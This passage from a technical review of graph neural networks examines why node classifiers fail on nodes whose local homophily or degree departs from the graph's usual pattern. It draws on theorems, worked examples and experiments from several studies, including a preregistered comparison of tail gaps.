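Now take a class 1 test node with the same degree but a local homophily of h + α. Its total is s + 2dα. Substituting this for x gives Loveland and colleagues' first theorem:

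z = y + b[α, −α], where b = d / (1 + d(2h − 1))

Here y is the correct answer, [1, 0], and the model predicts the class with the higher score. If α is zero, the scores equal y.

Suppose the graph is homophilic, with h = 0.8 and d = 10. Then s is 7 and b is 10/7, or about 1.43. The scores are 1 + 1.43α for the right class and −1.43α for the wrong one, and they are equal when α = −0.35. The model therefore misclassifies every node with local homophily below 0.45, that is, those with four or fewer of their ten neighbours in their own class. A node with two such neighbours scores 0.14 for the right class and 0.86 for the wrong one.

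In a heterophilic graph with h = 0.2 and d = 10, s is −5 and b is −2. The scores are 1 − 2α and 2α, which are equal when α = 0.25, so the model misclassifies every node with local homophily above 0.45. A node with eight of its ten neighbours in its own class gets scores of [−0.2, 1.2], though the first model would have classified it perfectly.

The threshold is 0.45 in both graphs because a test node's total lean is zero there. It is slightly below one half because the node's own features count as one more vote for its class. The training graph's homophily affects only which side of the threshold the model gets right. The features have no noise, so a model that used only features would make no errors here, and all the errors come from aggregation.

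*Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) proves a related result for noisy features. On a homophilic test graph, a fixed classifier becomes less likely to misclassify a node as the graph's homophily rises. This depends on the classifier, because in Loveland and colleagues' second case, higher homophily at test time causes errors for a classifier trained on a heterophilic graph.

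The reversal in heterophilic graphs also requires enough neighbours. The total s is negative only if the number of neighbours, d, is greater than 1 / (1 − 2h), which means at least two when h is 0.2 and at least six when h is 0.4. With fewer, a node's own features outweigh its neighbours', and the model does better on nodes with higher homophily, as it would in a homophilic graph. Loveland and colleagues suspect that this condition makes gaps smaller on real heterophilic graphs.

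They extend the analysis to two rounds of aggregation, (A + I)²XW, and conclude that performance generally degrades faster. Their formula doesn't support this conclusion for the predicted class. It assumes that a test node's neighbours have the same unusual homophily as the node, which makes the total lean the square of its one-layer value. A square cannot be negative, so the right class never gets the lower score. In the homophilic graph above, the node with two same-class neighbours now gets about [0.76, 0.24], so the model classifies it correctly. But if the node's neighbours follow the graph's usual pattern, its total lean is −47, compared with 49 for a typical node of its class, and the model misclassifies it again. The effect of a second layer therefore depends on whether unusual nodes cluster together.

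A second theorem covers models that keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' features. A shift in homophily usually affects these models less.

### GNNs and feature-only models on the same nodes

If aggregation causes the errors, a model without aggregation should do better on minority nodes. Mao and colleagues tested this by comparing a GCN with a plain MLP and with GLNN, the MLP that learns from a GNN's predictions. They used two homophilic citation networks, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. The table gives each model's accuracy on all test nodes.

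| Graph | GCN | GLNN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 77.9% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.4% | 71.7% | 54.0% |
| Squirrel | 54.7% | 52.3% | 30.1% |
| Chameleon | 68.0% | 39.2% | 49.0% |

They then grouped the test nodes by local homophily, in ranges 0.2 wide. On both citation networks, the MLP and GLNN beat the GCN on nodes with homophily below 0.4, and the GCN beat them on homophilic nodes. On the two Wikipedia networks, these feature-only models often did better than the GCN on homophilic nodes and worse on heterophilic ones.

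The comparison with GLNN on the citation networks is the most convincing. GLNN's average accuracy is within 0.3 points of the GCN's, so the two models are about equally good overall but differ in which nodes they classify correctly. GLNN is more accurate than the GCN on minority nodes, even though it learns from the GCN's predictions. The plain MLP trails the GCN by 9 and 17 points on average but is still more accurate on heterophilic nodes.

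The Chameleon results are weaker evidence. The plain MLP did worse than the GCN in every homophily range. Mao and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties, since nodes from different classes have unexpectedly similar features. GLNN is supposed to be the stronger baseline, but its overall accuracy on Chameleon was almost 10 points below the plain MLP's.

Mao and colleagues found the expected pattern on three more graphs, the citation network IGB-tiny, the social network Twitch-gamers, and Amazon-ratings. Actor, a network of actors who appear together, was an exception. The MLP beat the GCN overall, by 37.0% to 30.7%. The feature-only models did better on Actor's heterophilic majority and worse on its homophilic minority, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Mao and colleagues suggest that Actor's links carry little useful information, but they don't explain the reversal.

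### Distance and homophily difference in real graphs

The theory also predicts that aggregation should bring majority nodes closer to the training nodes of their class than minority nodes. Mao and colleagues measured this with what they call the relative discriminative ratio:

r = Σ over classes i of ‖μ(i, train) − μ(i, majority)‖ / ‖μ(i, train) − μ(i, minority)‖

Each μ is the average of one class's features, in either the training set or one group of test nodes. A lower ratio means the majority is closer to the training nodes, relative to the minority. In the example, the training average for the first class after aggregation is 0.48. The majority's average, 0.6, is 0.12 away and the minority's, −0.6, is 1.08 away, so each class contributes 0.11. Before aggregation, both groups have the same expected average, so neither is closer.

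On all four graphs, the ratio tended to fall as Mao and colleagues added rounds of aggregation. They found the same in the internal representations of trained GCNs. Because averages can hide differences between nodes, they also looked at individual test nodes. For each one, they found the nine training nodes with the closest features and, where most of the nine shared a class, checked whether the test node belonged to that class too. The advantage of majority-pattern nodes on this measure grew with aggregation on four citation networks. On Chameleon and Squirrel it grew for only two rounds and then declined, so the theory describes individual nodes in these heterophilic graphs less well.

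Mao and colleagues next tested whether the two quantities in their bound predict accuracy. For each test node, they found the training node with the closest features after two rounds of aggregation. They added the distance between the two nodes' aggregated features to the difference in their homophily, measured over neighbours two links away, and split the test nodes into five equal groups by this score. Accuracy fell clearly from the lowest-scoring group to the highest-scoring on all four graphs. They tested a GCN, a GAT, SGC, and two models designed to use more distant neighbours, GCNII and GPRGNN.

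The results were less regular when they used only one of the two quantities:

- With feature distance alone, GCN, SGC and GAT showed no clear trend across the first three groups on the heterophilic graphs.
- With homophily difference alone, there was no clear trend across the first three groups on any of the four graphs.
- On Twitch-gamers, accuracy rose with feature distance.
- On Amazon-ratings, homophily difference alone gave a clearer decline than the combined score.
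- On Actor, neither the combined score nor homophily difference alone gave the expected decline.

So each quantity seems to add something, and their relative importance varies from graph to graph. But the combined score weights them arbitrarily. Rescaling the features changes the distance but not the difference in homophily, so it could change which nodes fall in which group.

### Changing the homophily of some nodes

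Like the tests of distance, these tests compare different nodes, which may differ in more than homophily. For example, a mislabelled paper will tend to have low local homophily, and a model that predicts the paper's true subject will count as wrong.

Mao and colleagues tested this by adding links to Cora and Squirrel and retraining a GCN on each altered graph. They added links between classes on Cora, which is homophilic, and within classes on Squirrel, which is heterophilic. On Cora, they chose which classes to link by a fixed rule, so that nodes in the same class gained similar neighbours and the GCN could in principle learn the new pattern. Some runs added links only among the training nodes, and others only among a chosen set of test nodes. With 900 extra links, the average homophily of the chosen test nodes fell to 0.19 on Cora and rose to 0.61 on Squirrel.

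Accuracy generally fell as links were added, whichever group received them. The result for Squirrel's training nodes supports the theory best. Adding 13,500 links to these nodes raised their homophily to 0.45 but lowered accuracy on the test nodes, which the new links did not touch directly. This drop is hard to explain if homophily is simply good for GNNs, but it is what we should expect if the model learns a relation between neighbours and class that no longer holds for the test nodes.

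The experiment does not fully isolate homophily. Extra links also change the aggregated features and degrees of the nodes that receive them, and a two-layer GCN passes some of that change to their neighbours. A useful control would add the same kind of links to both groups, so that the groups still matched. If accuracy recovered, mismatch would be the likely cause. Mao and colleagues also tested a more extreme mismatch by training a GCN on majority nodes and testing it on minority nodes. Its accuracy fell far below its level on a random split.

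### Synthetic graphs with a chosen mix of patterns

Loveland and colleagues built graphs in which they could control how many nodes depart from the usual pattern. Their generator adds nodes one at a time and links each new node to 20 existing ones. A "uniformity" setting determines how many nodes get a random homophily level between 0 and 1 instead of the level chosen for the graph. Later links can change an earlier node's homophily, so the generator steers new links towards nodes that have drifted, to restore their original level.

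The main experiment used a uniformity of 0.5, so about half the nodes had a random level of local homophily. It covered five levels of graph homophily, from 0.1 to 0.9, with ten generated graphs for each setting. Each graph had two classes, 5,000 nodes and about 100,000 links. The experiment compared F1 across the four ranges of local homophily.

The MLP's F1 was about 0.75 in every range of local homophily, as expected when node features are unrelated to local homophily. GNNs reached 0.9 or more on nodes that followed the usual pattern. Their performance often fell as local homophily rose in low-homophily graphs and as it dropped in high-homophily graphs. At the intermediate graph homophily levels of 0.3 and 0.7, almost every model's F1 fell by about 0.2 as local homophily moved away from the graph's level.

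These graphs avoid several problems with real data. Rare nodes have the same kind of features as common ones, their labels are correct, and the ten repetitions reduce the effect of chance. The pattern also reverses between homophilous and heterophilous graphs, so low homophily cannot explain why a node is hard to classify in these graphs.

When Loveland and colleagues cut the training share from 50% to 30% and then 10%, the pattern stayed the same, and several models got worse on the rarest nodes. F1 for GCN, GAT and H2GCN (which was designed for heterophilic graphs) fell almost to zero in the ranges farthest from the graph's homophily. With two classes, a model that had failed to learn about these nodes should score near 0.5, so a score near zero means it assigns most of them to the wrong class, as the neighbours' average does in the worked example.

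Loveland and colleagues also raised uniformity to 0.75, which gave the training set more nodes at every level of homophily. The gaps became much smaller for all the GNNs, and the differences between models shrank too. They conclude that GNNs of any design can do well when training covers the whole range of homophily.

This is the most direct evidence that the mix of training nodes matters, but two things complicate it. First, higher uniformity also moves the graph's average local homophily toward 0.5. When the chosen homophily is 0.9, the expected average is about 0.70 at a uniformity of 0.5 and about 0.60 at 0.75. Part of the improvement may come from this graph-wide change. Second, in the worked example, more minority nodes would have made the neighbours' average less useful, so the GNNs here must have used something else to tell the patterns apart. They had at least two layers and access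 to each node's own features, and either could have helped.

### Real graphs by homophily range

Loveland and colleagues then tested the same models on five real graphs. Cora and Coauthor-CS (a co-authorship network of computer scientists) are homophilic, while Wisconsin, Squirrel and arxiv-year are heterophilic. On these graphs, they reported each GNN's F1 minus the MLP's.

On both homophilic graphs, the GNN's lead over the MLP was nearly 0.6 smaller on nodes far from the graph's homophily than on nodes near it. A GNN that led by 0.1 on typical nodes, for instance, would trail by about 0.5 on the rarest ones. Every GNN tested did worse than the MLP on the most heterophilic nodes, so using the links hurt performance on them. H2GCN generally held up better than the other GNNs.

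The decline on the heterophilic graphs was smaller, at 0.2 to 0.4. On arxiv-year, each model did best in the range closest to the graph's own homophily, as the theory predicts. The results on the other two graphs, Wisconsin and Squirrel, are harder to interpret. GNNs trailed the MLP in nearly every range on both, including the ranges that contain most of the nodes, where a GNN that has learned the usual pattern should at least do well.

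On Squirrel, performance also stopped falling in the highest range. Loveland and colleagues note that this range has few nodes, and that Squirrel contains duplicates, which may leak information from training to test nodes and make some ranges easier. Their overall result on Squirrel also conflicts with that of Mao and colleagues, whose GCN beat the MLP by almost 25 points. Because the two studies disagree about whether Squirrel's links help at all, their agreement on which nodes the links help most deserves less weight.

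The evidence is therefore much stronger for rare heterophilic nodes in homophilic graphs than for rare homophilic nodes in heterophilic ones. Loveland and colleagues' theorem allows for some asymmetry, because the reversal in a heterophilic graph occurs only when nodes have enough neighbours. But low degree is an unlikely explanation on Squirrel, where 5,201 nodes share 198,493 links, or about 76 neighbours each on average.

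## The view that some neighbourhoods are less informative, however common they are

The theories of distance and of mismatched homophily both trace a GNN's errors to its training nodes. Another possibility is that some neighbourhoods contain little information about a node's class, whichever nodes have labels. Low-degree nodes are the clearest test of this idea. GNNs tend to do worse on them, which researchers call "degree bias", even though they outnumber high-degree nodes in most real graphs. A shortage of similar training nodes is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

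### How accuracy depends on the number of neighbours

In this version of the earlier two-class example, every node follows the same pattern, and each neighbour has an 80% chance of sharing the node's class. Each node's feature still averages +1 or −1, and the model again uses zero as the threshold for the neighbours' average.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, gives the mean and variance of that average for a node in the first class with d neighbours:

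- mean: (2h − 1)r
- variance: (4h(1 − h)r² + σ²) / d

Here h is the chance that a neighbour shares the node's class, r is the distance of each class mean from zero, and σ is the standard deviation of the features. In the example, the mean is 0.6 at every degree d, and the variance is 1.64/d. Chance differences in how many neighbours share the node's class contribute 0.64 of the 1.64, and noise in the neighbours' features contributes the other 1. Averaging over more neighbours reduces both sources of variance.

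| Information used | Nodes classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of 1 neighbour | 70.5% |
| Average of 2 neighbours | 75.3% |
| Average of 5 neighbours | 85.1% |
| Average of 20 neighbours | 98.0% |
| The node's own feature | 84.1% |

A node needs at least five neighbours before the average of their features predicts its class better than its own feature does. The minimum of three given earlier holds only if exactly 80% of each node's neighbours share its class. More labels would not help the nodes with one neighbour, since zero is already the best classification threshold at every degree. The model would still score 70.5% on these nodes if every node in the graph had only one neighbour.

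Some methods directly account for the fact that some neighbourhoods are less informative. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) describes a method that predicts numerical values by averaging over neighbourhoods. The averaging is most stable when neighbourhoods are large, so on real graphs the method is used only for high-degree nodes, and a GCN predicts values for the rest.

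However, a high degree is not always an advantage. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares graphs with different maximum degrees and finds that the maximum affects a GCN's error much less when the model averages over neighbours than when it sums them. Because it compares whole graphs, the study does not show which nodes the errors occur at.

### Early evidence from four graphs

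In *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) looked for degree bias in Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Reddit, a network of online posts. Most nodes in all four networks have few links. The team trained GCNs with Kipf and Welling's settings and plotted the error rate against degree. Among low-degree nodes, the error rate fell significantly as degree rose.

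Tang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Low-degree nodes receive less information during aggregation, as in the example above. They are also less likely to have a labelled neighbour, which the researchers confirmed by plotting that probability against degree. The second reason concerns where the labels are, so it has more in common with the distance theory.

Direct links to labelled nodes cannot explain much of the gap on PubMed, where only 60 papers are labelled. If those labels fell at random, a paper with one link would have a 0.3% chance of a labelled neighbour, and a paper with ten links would have a 3% chance. A two-layer GCN also uses nodes two links away, and a paper is more likely to have a labelled node within that range, but for most papers it is still unlikely.

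Tang and colleagues also score each node by how strongly its final representation responds to the features of each labelled node, added up over all labelled nodes. They prove that in an untrained GCN this score grows with the square root of the node's degree, so a node with nine neighbours scores three times as high as a node with one. The proof assumes that every neighbour offers equally good routes to the labelled nodes. Without that assumption the result can fail, because even a node with many neighbours scores zero if it is too far from every labelled node. The theorem also concerns sensitivity before training, which need not translate into accuracy afterwards.

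Recent work mostly assumes that small neighbourhoods carry less information. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) again reports more errors on low-degree nodes and attributes them to the few messages these nodes receive. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes the same argument for models that learn by comparing altered copies of a graph, and *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) makes it for graphs that an attacker has tampered with. All three focus on correcting the bias, so they add little evidence about its cause.

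### Eleven explanations in 38 papers

In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) surveyed 38 papers on degree bias and found 11 explanations. The most common, given in 21 papers, is that the neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes contain too little information or too much noise. Another, given in seven, is that high-degree nodes dominate training because they have more links. Other explanations are that high-degree nodes have more neighbours of their own class, or are more likely to be labelled.

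Some of these explanations conflict. Three papers claim that the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, while another claims that they vary more. Only three of the 38 papers explicitly link a node's degree to its training and test error in a theoretical analysis. Subramonian and colleagues also object to the CSBM, the random-graph model behind much of the theory of homophily. As a CSBM graph grows, node degrees within each class concentrate around a single value, but many real social networks have a few highly connected nodes and a large number with few links.

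### What determines the chance of an error

Their own theory keeps the graph and the labels fixed and treats each node's features as a random draw from its class. Consider a test node, its correct class and one wrong class. The model gives each class a score, and the lead is the correct class's score minus the wrong one's. If the lead is positive on average, then

probability that the wrong class scores higher ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = (average lead)² / (variance of the lead)

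For example, if the lead averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, R is 4 and the bound is 20%. The bound holds for any classifier, including an MLP, and for any distribution of the lead, which makes it loose. If the lead in this example were normally distributed, the actual probability would be 2.3%. With several classes, the probabilities for the wrong classes can also add up.

The next step connects R to the graph. Subramonian and colleagues simplify the GNN to a linear model in which a node's scores combine its own features with averages over nodes one link away, two links away and so on, up to L. They show that

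R ≥ (sum of β(l))² / (M(L + 1) × sum of α(l))

Both sums run from l = 0 to L, and M is a cap on how much the features of a single node can vary the lead. The other two quantities describe a random walk, which starts at the node and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step:

- β(l) is the prediction homogeneity, the average lead that the model gives the correct class at the nodes where a walk of l steps can end. It is high when those nodes share the test node's class and the model scores them correctly.
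- α(l) is the collision probability, the chance that two separate walks of l steps end at the same node. It is low when the walks can reach many different nodes.

Two walks of zero steps from the same node both end at that node, so α(0) is 1. After one step, two walks from a node of degree d end at the same neighbour with probability 1/d. With one layer, the inverse of the sum is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/d), which is 0.50 at degree 1, 0.91 at degree 10 and 0.99 at degree 100. It stays below 1 because extra neighbours don't reduce the noise in the node's own features. Adding neighbours to a node that has only one can therefore at most double this lower limit on R, unless the prediction homogeneity also changes.

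The eight-paper graph shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose that M is 1, and that each paper's features give a lead of +1 to that paper's own class. The bounds on the probability of an error are then:

| Paper | Neighbours | Neighbours in its class | β(0) + β(1) | α(0) + α(1) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 40% |
| H | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 86% |

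H has a worse bound than A only because it has fewer neighbours. D has as many neighbours as A but a far worse bound than H, so a mixed neighbourhood worsens the bound more here than a small one does.

Subramonian and colleagues conclude that high-degree nodes tend to have a lower probability of misclassification however the GNN is trained. But they have shown only that these nodes tend to have a smaller upper bound on that probability, and they acknowledge that a matching lower bound would need further assumptions. Prediction homogeneity also depends on training, and tends to be higher when a node's neighbours have labels, because the model is more likely to classify those neighbours correctly and by a wide margin. So the theory does not fully separate the effect of what a neighbourhood contains from the effect of where the labels are.

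The theory does help with the conflict over how much representations vary. It compares two ways of averaging, random-walk normalisation and symmetric normalisation. Navuluru and colleagues classify GraphSAGE's plain average as the first and the GCN's weighting by both nodes' degrees as the second.

Under random-walk normalisation, low-degree nodes have more variable representations. Under symmetric normalisation, high-degree nodes do, because a node's representation grows roughly with the square root of its degree. But their average lead grows by the same factor, so R stays almost unchanged. The greater variability of high-degree nodes in some models therefore does not cause degree bias.

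### How quickly the model learns each node

The type of normalisation also affects training. For a linear GNN with symmetric normalisation, Subramonian and colleagues show that one training step can change a node's loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, by at most

√d × √2 × η × ‖ε‖ × sum of ‖χ(l)‖

Here η is the training step size, ε is the model's current error on the training nodes, and χ(l) measures how similar those nodes' surroundings are to this node's. If the other terms are equal, the limit is ten times as high for a node with 100 neighbours as for a node with one. With random-walk normalisation, the corresponding limit has no factor of √d.

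They compared the 100 training nodes of lowest degree with the 100 of highest degree. With symmetric normalisation, the loss fell more slowly for the low-degree nodes on every graph they tested. On CiteSeer, the two groups' losses overlapped for about the first 20 passes through the training data under both random-walk normalisation and attention. On the other homophilic graphs, however, the loss generally fell faster for high-degree nodes even under random-walk normalisation. The factor of √d is therefore only part of the reason. Another may be that low-degree nodes share fewer neighbours with the rest of the training set.

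The difference in speed matters most when training stops early. With enough training, all three types of GNN reached the highest training accuracy their design allows, often close to 100%. This makes another of the 11 explanations unlikely, namely that GNNs are unable to tell low-degree nodes apart.

### Tests on eight networks

Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory on two citation networks (CiteSeer and Cora_ML), two co-authorship networks, two Amazon product networks, and the Wikipedia networks Chameleon and Squirrel. They used three-layer GNNs with the usual non-linear functions, which the theory leaves out. They ran each model ten times with different random seeds.

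On the six homophilic networks, nodes with a higher degree had a higher inverse collision probability and generally a lower test loss. On Chameleon and Squirrel, which are heterophilic, high-degree nodes had no such advantage. This is consistent with the theory, because high-degree nodes in these two networks have more heterophilic neighbourhoods, which brings their prediction homogeneity closer to zero and offsets the benefit of having many neighbours.

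These results show that degree is associated with loss, but they do not isolate the effect of aggregation. None of the three models used features alone, so the results cannot rule out that low-degree nodes' own features are also less informative. In CiteSeer, low-degree nodes are more concentrated in a few classes, so class composition could explain part of the difference there.

### Why another study found no trend with degree

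Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear trend in performance with degree or the other centrality measures on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, except for a few combinations of model and graph. They argue that these measures describe a test node's position in the graph but not its relationship to the labelled nodes.

| Study | Graphs | Labelled nodes | Measure | Result for high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
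| Tang and colleagues | Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Reddit | 20 per class on the citation networks | Error rate by degree | Fewer errors |
| Ma and colleagues | Cora, Citeseer, PubMed | 20 per class | Accuracy in 5 equal groups | No clear trend |
| Ma and colleagues | ogbn-arxiv | 60% of nodes | Accuracy in 20 equal groups | Higher accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | ogbn-products | A smaller share | Accuracy in 20 equal groups | No clear trend |
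| Subramonian and colleagues | Six homophilic networks | 50% to 96% of nodes | Test loss by degree | Lower loss |
| Subramonian and colleagues | Chameleon, Squirrel | 34% and 71% of nodes | Test loss by degree | No advantage |

The number of labels may explain part of the disagreement. With only 60 labels on PubMed, a paper's distance from the nearest labelled one could matter more than its number of neighbours. When most nodes have labels, almost every test node is close to one of them, so differences between neighbourhoods should be easier to see. The trend on ogbn-arxiv fits this explanation, but Ma and colleagues suggest another, that degree may be related to aggregated-feature distance when the training set is very large.

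Neither explanation accounts for the results of Tang and colleagues, who found a trend on the same three citation networks with the same number of labels. The studies may disagree because they group nodes differently. In Tang and colleagues' plots, the error rate falls most at the lowest degrees, and groups of equal size can hide that drop. If 40% of test nodes had one neighbour, two of the five groups would contain only such nodes, and any difference between those two would be due to chance. Tang and colleagues also used the standard split to choose training nodes, while Ma and colleagues averaged over 40 random splits.

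The choice between loss and accuracy also matters, because high-degree nodes can have a lower average loss without being classified correctly any more often. Suppose a two-class model with symmetric normalisation scores the correct class 0.5 above the other at a node with one neighbour, and 1.5 above it at a node with nine. The model classifies both nodes correctly, but it gives the correct class a probability of 62% at the first node, for a loss of 0.47, and 82% at the second, for a loss of 0.20. This difference in scale cannot fully explain the lower loss at high-degree nodes, because the loss also fell with degree under random-walk normalisation, which does not scale up their scores.

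The evidence for degree bias is therefore good on homophilic graphs with many labels and mixed on graphs with few labels. A better test would keep the graph and degree groups fixed, vary the share of labelled nodes, and report both accuracy and loss, with an MLP for comparison.

### When heterophilic neighbourhoods are informative

How informative a neighbourhood is depends on both the number of neighbours and how much each one reveals about the node's class. A neighbour can be informative without sharing that class. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* gives the example of a graph with two classes, blue and orange, in which every link joins a blue node to an orange one. Blue nodes have the feature 0 and orange nodes the feature 1. After one round of averaging over neighbours, every blue node has the value 1 and every orange node has 0, so the values still separate the classes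 perfectly.

The same holds for more classes if each has its own typical mix of neighbours. The paper assumes that a node's class determines the distribution from which its neighbours' classes are drawn, and that each neighbour is an independent draw. All nodes in a class then have the same expected representation after aggregation, and

probability of being at least t away from it ≤ 2m × exp(−d t² / (2ρ²B²m))

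where m is the number of features, ρ is the most that the trained weights can stretch a representation, and B is the largest size of any feature. The degree d is in the exponent, so this limit shrinks quickly as nodes gain neighbours. But a tight cluster is useful only if the other classes have their clusters elsewhere, which requires them to have different mixes of neighbours.

An experiment on Cora tests this by adding links between classes. In one version, each class gained neighbours from particular other classes. One class, for example, gained them equally from two others. As links were added, the share of links joining nodes of the same class fell from 0.81 to 0.25. The GCN's accuracy first fell, then rose to 86%, higher than on the original graph.

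Part of this recovery could come from the nodes' higher degree, since lowering edge homophily from 0.81 to 0.25 by adding links between classes more than tripled the number of links. Another version of the experiment kept the number of links and the homophily the same but chose some of the new links' classes at random, which made the classes' neighbourhoods more alike. At a homophily of 0.25, accuracy fell as more of the links were chosen this way. This is strong evidence that the mix of neighbours matters separately from both homophily and degree.

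Real heterophilic graphs differ in the same way. In Chameleon, where a GCN does much better than an MLP, nodes of the same class generally have more similar mixes of neighbours than nodes of different classes. In Actor, where the GCN does worse than the MLP, these mixes are about as similar between classes as within them. This supports Mao and colleagues' suggestion that Actor's links carry little useful information.

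### Measuring how much a neighbour reveals

Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, introduced a measure called label informativeness:

LI = 1 − H(y | y′) / H(y)

Here y and y′ are the classes of the nodes at the two ends of a random link. H(y) is the uncertainty about y, in bits, and H(y | y′) is the uncertainty that remains once y′ is known. LI is 0 if a neighbour's class gives no information about a node's own class, and 1 if it fully determines it.

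A graph with four equally common classes and no links within a class has zero homophily, but its label informativeness (LI) depends on which classes link to each other. If classes 1 and 2 link only to each other, and so do classes 3 and 4, a neighbour's class determines the node's class and LI is 1. If nodes instead link at random to the other three classes, a neighbour's class rules out only one of the four. Uncertainty about the node's class then falls from 2 bits to 1.58, so LI is 0.21.

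With two equal classes, LI is 0.28 when homophily is 0.8 or 0.2, and zero when homophily is 0.5. Platonov and colleagues found that LI agrees better with GNN performance than homophily measures do, and *ASEHybrid* (2026) also describes LI as much more strongly correlated with performance.

LI describes a single link, so it leaves out the benefit of having many. In a graph with two equal classes and homophily of 0.8, LI is 0.28 however many neighbours a node has. But a model that knows the class of every neighbour and predicts the most common one is correct 80% of the time with one neighbour, 90% with three and 94% with five. *On Local Aggregation in Heterophilic Graphs* (2021) proposes a measure that includes this benefit, based on how much the classes of all of a node's neighbours together reveal about its own.

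LI is also an average over the whole graph, so it can be misleading when the graph mixes two patterns. If all nodes have the same degree, and half have a homophily of 0.8 and half 0.2, LI is zero, although it would be 0.28 within either half.

Poor information can explain only part of the gap between common and rare patterns. In Loveland and colleagues' synthetic graphs, some GNNs scored close to zero on the rarest nodes. If those nodes' neighbours had revealed nothing, the models would have been guessing between two classes, and guessing could not produce scores that low.

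## Whether rare nodes are hard because they are rare

In a homophilic graph, the rare nodes are the heterophilic ones, so a GNN's errors on them could come from their rarity or from heterophily itself. Testing on heterophilic graphs as well can separate the two causes, because the rare nodes there are homophilic.

| If the cause is | In a homophilic graph | In a heterophilic graph |
|---|---|---|
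| Rarity | Heterophilic nodes do worse | Homophilic nodes do worse |
| Heterophily | Heterophilic nodes do worse | Heterophilic nodes do worse |

Ness and colleagues ran this test in an August 2026 study and found large gaps on two homophilic graphs but no consistent gap on three heterophilic ones. They conclude that their findings fit about equally well with the explanation that heterophilic nodes are harder whether they are rare or common.

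### A preregistered comparison

Ness and colleagues preregistered their questions and methods on 10 July 2026, before running the experiments. This is valuable because the choice of metric can reverse a result. They also list their departures from the plan. For example, they dropped a rule that excluded classes with fewer than ten test nodes in the rare tail from some comparisons, because they came to see it as arbitrary. After this change, their results for Roman-empire were less conclusive.

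They trained seven models (MLP, GCN, GraphSAGE, H2GCN, GPR-GNN, ACM-GCN and LINKX) on PubMed, ogbn-arxiv, Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings and arxiv-year. ACM-GCN learns for each node how to mix its own features with averages over its neighbours and differences from them. LINKX uses a node's row in the table of links as an input instead of averaging its neighbours' features.

Each combination of model and graph had 30 runs, for a total of 1,050. On four graphs, the runs combine several training splits with several random seeds. On ogbn-arxiv, which has one official split by date, the runs differ only in the seed.

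For each run, the tail gap is the score on the whole test set minus the score on the rare tail. The tail contains nodes with local homophily below 0.25 in the homophilic graphs and at least 0.75 in the heterophilic ones, except on Roman-empire, where the threshold is 0.5. The 95% intervals are narrow (the GCN's on PubMed runs from 0.358 to 0.369), but they cover only variation between splits and seeds, so they can't be used to predict the result on a fourth heterophilic graph.

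### The tail gaps

The table shows the average macro-F1 gaps. A positive gap means that a model did worse on the rare tail.

| Graph | Rare tail | MLP | GCN | Range across the six GNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Low homophily | +0.208 | +0.364 | +0.299 to +0.364 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Low homophily | +0.102 | +0.332 | +0.173 to +0.356 |
| Roman-empire | High homophily | +0.022 | −0.025 | −0.025 to +0.160 |
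| Amazon-ratings | High homophily | −0.044 | −0.408 | −0.419 to −0.157 |
| arxiv-year | High homophily | +0.028 | +0.070 | −0.024 to +0.070 |

The gaps on the homophilic graphs are large. On PubMed, the GCN's macro-F1 was about 0.88 on the whole test set and 0.51 on the tail.

The MLP, which never uses the links, also did worse on both of these tails. Its gap is more than half the size of the GCN's on PubMed and almost a third on ogbn-arxiv, so part of the gap doesn't come from using the graph. A paper that cites mostly work from other subjects may share their vocabulary or have a doubtful label, and either would make it hard for any model to classify. But using the links adds to the problem, since the MLP scored higher than any of the GNNs on the tails of both homophilic graphs.

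The heterophilic graphs don't show the same pattern. On Amazon-ratings, every GNN did much better on the rare homophilic products than on the test set as a whole, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rarity alone made nodes hard. On Roman-empire, five of the six GNNs did worse on the tail. On arxiv-year, GCN and LINKX had gaps of about 0.07, and the other four GNNs had gaps within 0.03 of zero.

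### Adjusting for the classes in the tail

To correct for class composition, Ness and colleagues reweight the tail's classes to match the whole test set. For accuracy, the adjusted score is

sum over classes i of w(i) × a(i)

where w(i) is the share of class i in the whole test set and a(i) is the model's accuracy on the tail nodes of that class. If a class is missing from the tail, they leave it out of both scores. For macro-F1, they apply the same weights to the counts of true and predicted classes, because precision depends on errors from other classes too.

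The GCN's results on arxiv-year show why this matters:

| GCN on arxiv-year | Accuracy gap | Macro-F1 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | −0.075 | +0.070 |
| After adjustment | +0.088 | +0.061 |

Before adjusting for the mix of classes, the GCN seems to do better on tail papers by accuracy but worse by macro-F1. Its accuracy is high on these papers because more of them come from the classes it classifies well. Adjusting to the usual mix of classes moves the accuracy gap by 16 points, and the GCN then does worse on the tail by both measures. Comparing tail papers with other papers in the same class, and averaging over the classes, gives a similar accuracy gap of 6.3 points.

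Adjustment hardly changes the macro-F1 gaps on the two homophilic graphs. On Amazon-ratings, the GCN's gap falls further, to −0.509. On Roman-empire, all the gaps fall, leaving three GNNs better on the tail and three worse, with gaps from −0.096 for GCN to +0.106 for GraphSAGE.

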